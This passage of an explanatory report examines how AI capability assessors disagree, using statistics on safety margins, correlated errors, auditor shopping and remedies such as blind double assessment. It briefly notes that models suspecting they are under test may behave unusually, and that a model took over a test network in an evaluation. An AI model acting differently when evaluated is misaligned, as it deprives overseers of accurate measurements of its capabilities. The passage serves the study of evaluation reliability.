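Setting such a margin requires a value for s, which companies don't publish. The three institutes' scores on the reading test have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. With that value, a line at 80 would have its trigger at about 72. Three scores are far too few for a reliable figure, and these teams had chosen different instructions on purpose. But any company could produce a better figure by having several teams test the same model separately.

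The EU's Code of Practice expects the margin to cover more than assessor error. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin should also allow for a model becoming more capable after its assessment and for people getting round the safeguards. They find that companies' thresholds often include no margin. If a model's capability could rise by 0.5 s before the next assessment, a margin of 1.64 s would have to increase to 2.14 s. More frequent assessment would therefore allow a narrower margin.

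The choice of tests also affects how late a company notices that a model has crossed a red line. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models this delay mathematically and recommends dividing effort between tests close to what current models can do and tests for more severe capabilities. The first kind lets testers follow the models' progress, and the second limits how long a sudden jump could go unnoticed.

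### When assessors share their mistakes

A larger panel helps much less if its members make the same mistakes. Let r be the correlation between any two assessors' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. For n assessors:

variance of the average = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but r stays the same. The table gives the margin that holds misses at the line to 5%:

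| Number of assessors | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 s | 1.64 s | 1.64 s |
| 3 | 0.95 s | 1.34 s | 1.53 s |
| 9 | 0.55 s | 1.23 s | 1.49 s |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.16 s | 1.47 s |

When assessors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, most of the possible gain from adding assessors comes from the first two added. Shared errors also weaken the rule that any one of three assessors can trigger action. At the same correlation, all three miss a model 0.5 s above the line 11% of the time, compared with 3% if their errors were independent.

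*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) expresses the same mathematics as an effective number of opinions, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of assessors and r is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most two independent assessors. The paper cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.44. Human work can have the same problem. In an older experiment the paper describes, 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict.

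Assessors of AI models are likely to share errors because they often use the same public tests. Seah and colleagues found that the choice of test affected scores more than anything else they varied. One model solved 67.5% of the tasks in one set of hacking challenges and 10.5% in another. Two teams using the same set would agree closely, but their view of what the model can do would depend heavily on which set they used. Assessors may also share errors because models that suspect they are being tested may behave unusually for all of them. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that this complicates the validity of their results.

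An assessor with a different method can therefore help more than many with the same one. Suppose a hundred teams use a popular test that always misses the same 20% of dangerous capabilities. Adding one team whose unrelated method misses 30% of dangerous capabilities would reduce the share that everyone misses from 20% to 6% (0.2 × 0.3).

### Choosing a lenient assessor

When assessors disagree, a company that can choose its assessor can benefit by picking a lenient one. Suppose five independent assessors are available. The chance that at least one of them would put a model below the line is 84% if the model is 0.5 s above it, and 58% if the model is 1 s above it. On average, the lowest of the five estimates is 1.16 s below the true value, so the company gains more from finding the most lenient assessor when disagreement is larger.

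The company can choose a lenient assessor before seeing any verdicts, because it could learn from assessors' earlier work which ones tend to be lenient. It may do so honestly, if it believes that the strictest assessor is unreasonable.

Companies can often choose their assessor. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many early audits described as external, the developer selected and paid the assessor, defined what to examine, and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the company under review still pays for most third-party audits of algorithms. A company that can't choose the assessor may still be able to choose the test, and a developer that wanted to look safe would prefer the harder set of hacking challenges.

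*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and other ways of paying for audits. Another proposal is for regulators to keep a list of auditors and rotate assignments. If a regulator picked one of the five assessors at random, the chance of a lenient verdict on the model 0.5 s above the line would fall from 84% to 31%. The remaining 31% comes from error, so reducing it would require a safety margin or more assessors.

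### How much the disagreement matters

Disagreement hardly matters for most AI models, because they are far from a catastrophic threshold. An assessor would misjudge a model 2 s away from the line only about 2% of the time. But companies build each model to be more capable than the last, so they eventually have to make decisions close to the line. For example, Anthropic's estimated acceleration was 1.97, against a threshold of 2. In the AgentStripes study, varying the cut-offs and other scoring rules changed the final level of a median of 10 out of 30 agents, so a third were close enough to a boundary for the rules to matter.

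Repeated assessment would catch many of the misses if the errors were independent. Suppose a company assesses three successive models, one at the line, one 0.5 s above it and one 1 s above it. An assessor would miss all three 2% of the time if the errors were independent, but 16% of the time if the error were identical each time, as could happen if the company used the same flawed test throughout.

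Capability lines can also refer to something everyone can observe, which does restore agreement. Two assessors should rarely disagree about whether a model has taken over a test network, as GPT-6 Astra did in the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test. But they could still disagree about whether that network resembles a power company's. Limits on computing power have the same weakness, because they are precise but only loosely related to danger.

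Observable tests still help, because people can argue over their validity before anyone knows the result. A company that has to name its test and pass mark in advance can't wait to see which test its new model fails and then choose that one. Gupta and colleagues recommend this for weapons studies, along with a fixed definition of a non-expert. For biology, they defined a non-expert as someone who had completed at least one college course in a related subject but had not finished a degree. Another team might reasonably set different limits, but it would know exactly which limits it disagreed with.

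Some people would rather restrict uses of AI than capabilities. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons doesn't require anyone to measure how capable the system is. But assessors also disagree about uses, especially in borderline cases, and some bans, such as the EU's ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes, partly depend on capability.

Red lines based on use also come too late for some dangers. If a model can design a weapon, a ban on using it that way will not deter a terrorist who has obtained a copy, and the authorities may learn of the use only after the attack. Somebody therefore has to assess in advance whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, however unreliable that assessment is. A red line based on use may well be the better choice for harms that a court can punish and partly remedy.

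### Remedies and the evidence for them

Blind double assessment has the most direct support. Two or more teams assess the same model without seeing each other's results or the company's verdict. In the 2024 exercise, Singapore's initial maths score was more than six points too low, and the institutes found the cause only because they had separate results to compare. But this was one exercise on an easy test, and it corrected a measurement rather than a decision about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

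Double assessment alone can't settle who is right, so it also needs a rule for disagreement. *CRAB-H* (2026), a proposal for certifying autonomous systems in healthcare, requires at least three independent evaluators for safety-critical matters. If they don't agree well enough on an aspect of the system, nobody certifies that aspect, and operating requirements cover it instead. A similar rule for AI models could impose the stricter safeguards whenever two assessors disagree. If the assessors' errors were independent, this would reduce misses from 31% to 10% for a model 0.5 s above the line, but a model 0.5 s below it would face a false alarm 52% of the time.

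Assessors can also use reference cases, comparing a new model with one they have already judged instead of asking whether it is dangerous. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes checking whether a new model consistently scores lower on biology tests than an earlier one. Shared error helps here because it cancels out. If the test's error on each model has standard deviation s, and the two errors have correlation r, the variance of the difference between the estimates is 2s²(1 − r). The standard deviation of the difference is 0.63s at r = 0.8, which is smaller than the error in either estimate, but rises to 1.41s at r = 0.

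The error cancels only if the models resemble each other. A new model that is better at recognising tests may score lower while being more capable. Tests are also hard to rank by difficulty. Irregular sorts its challenges by predicted difficulty, yet Astra solved 30% of those rated medium and 39% of those rated hard. If each new model is allowed to be a little more capable than the last approved one, the limit can rise without anyone deciding to raise it. To prevent that, assessors would have to keep the same reference model for years.

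Other industries have long used numerical tolerances, such as the British nuclear regulators' limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises AI companies for departing from such practices. It gives the example of engineers' safety integrity levels, the strictest of which allows a failure probability of 0.001% to 0.01%.

The two nuclear limits are a factor of 100 apart, which makes them fairly tolerant of error. If an assessor's estimates were typically wrong by a factor of ten (one standard deviation), the assessor would mistake a risk at the upper limit for a broadly acceptable one only about 2% of the time. With a typical error of a factor of 100, this would happen 16% of the time.

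Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI may well be that uncertain. Nuclear engineers can calculate how separate failures would combine to cause an accident, and they have records of how often many components fail. Ziosi and colleagues point out that some AI risks have no historical data at all. Stating the tolerance as a number would still save assessors from guessing what "acceptable" means, but they would continue to disagree about whether a model exceeds it.

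Structured expert elicitation is meant to improve the estimates. Experts separately give probabilities with ranges, explain their reasoning, and may then revise their answers. The organisers can also ask questions with known answers and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. Testing experts this way is harder for AI catastrophes, because there are no past cases to ask about. Ziosi and colleagues accept that elicitation may be necessary for such risks, but say its proper use and limits for frontier AI remain underexplored.

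Elicitation can reduce random errors, but it may not be enough when experts disagree because they are applying different principles, as the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies did. Jafari and colleagues found that the psychiatrists' agreement on how clearly a reply stated the limits of AI was below the level expected by chance (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20). Weapons experts who disagree about how much help is "meaningful" might also be applying different principles.

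Published dissent has the weakest evidence that it works. METR has publicly disagreed with parts of Anthropic's risk reports, but nobody can show that this changed a decision. Dissent does make it harder for a company to hide that it chose a lenient assessor, provided that the company can't remove it. With very little effort, a company could also print each assessor's separate estimate next to its own, which would give outsiders the figures they need to work out s.
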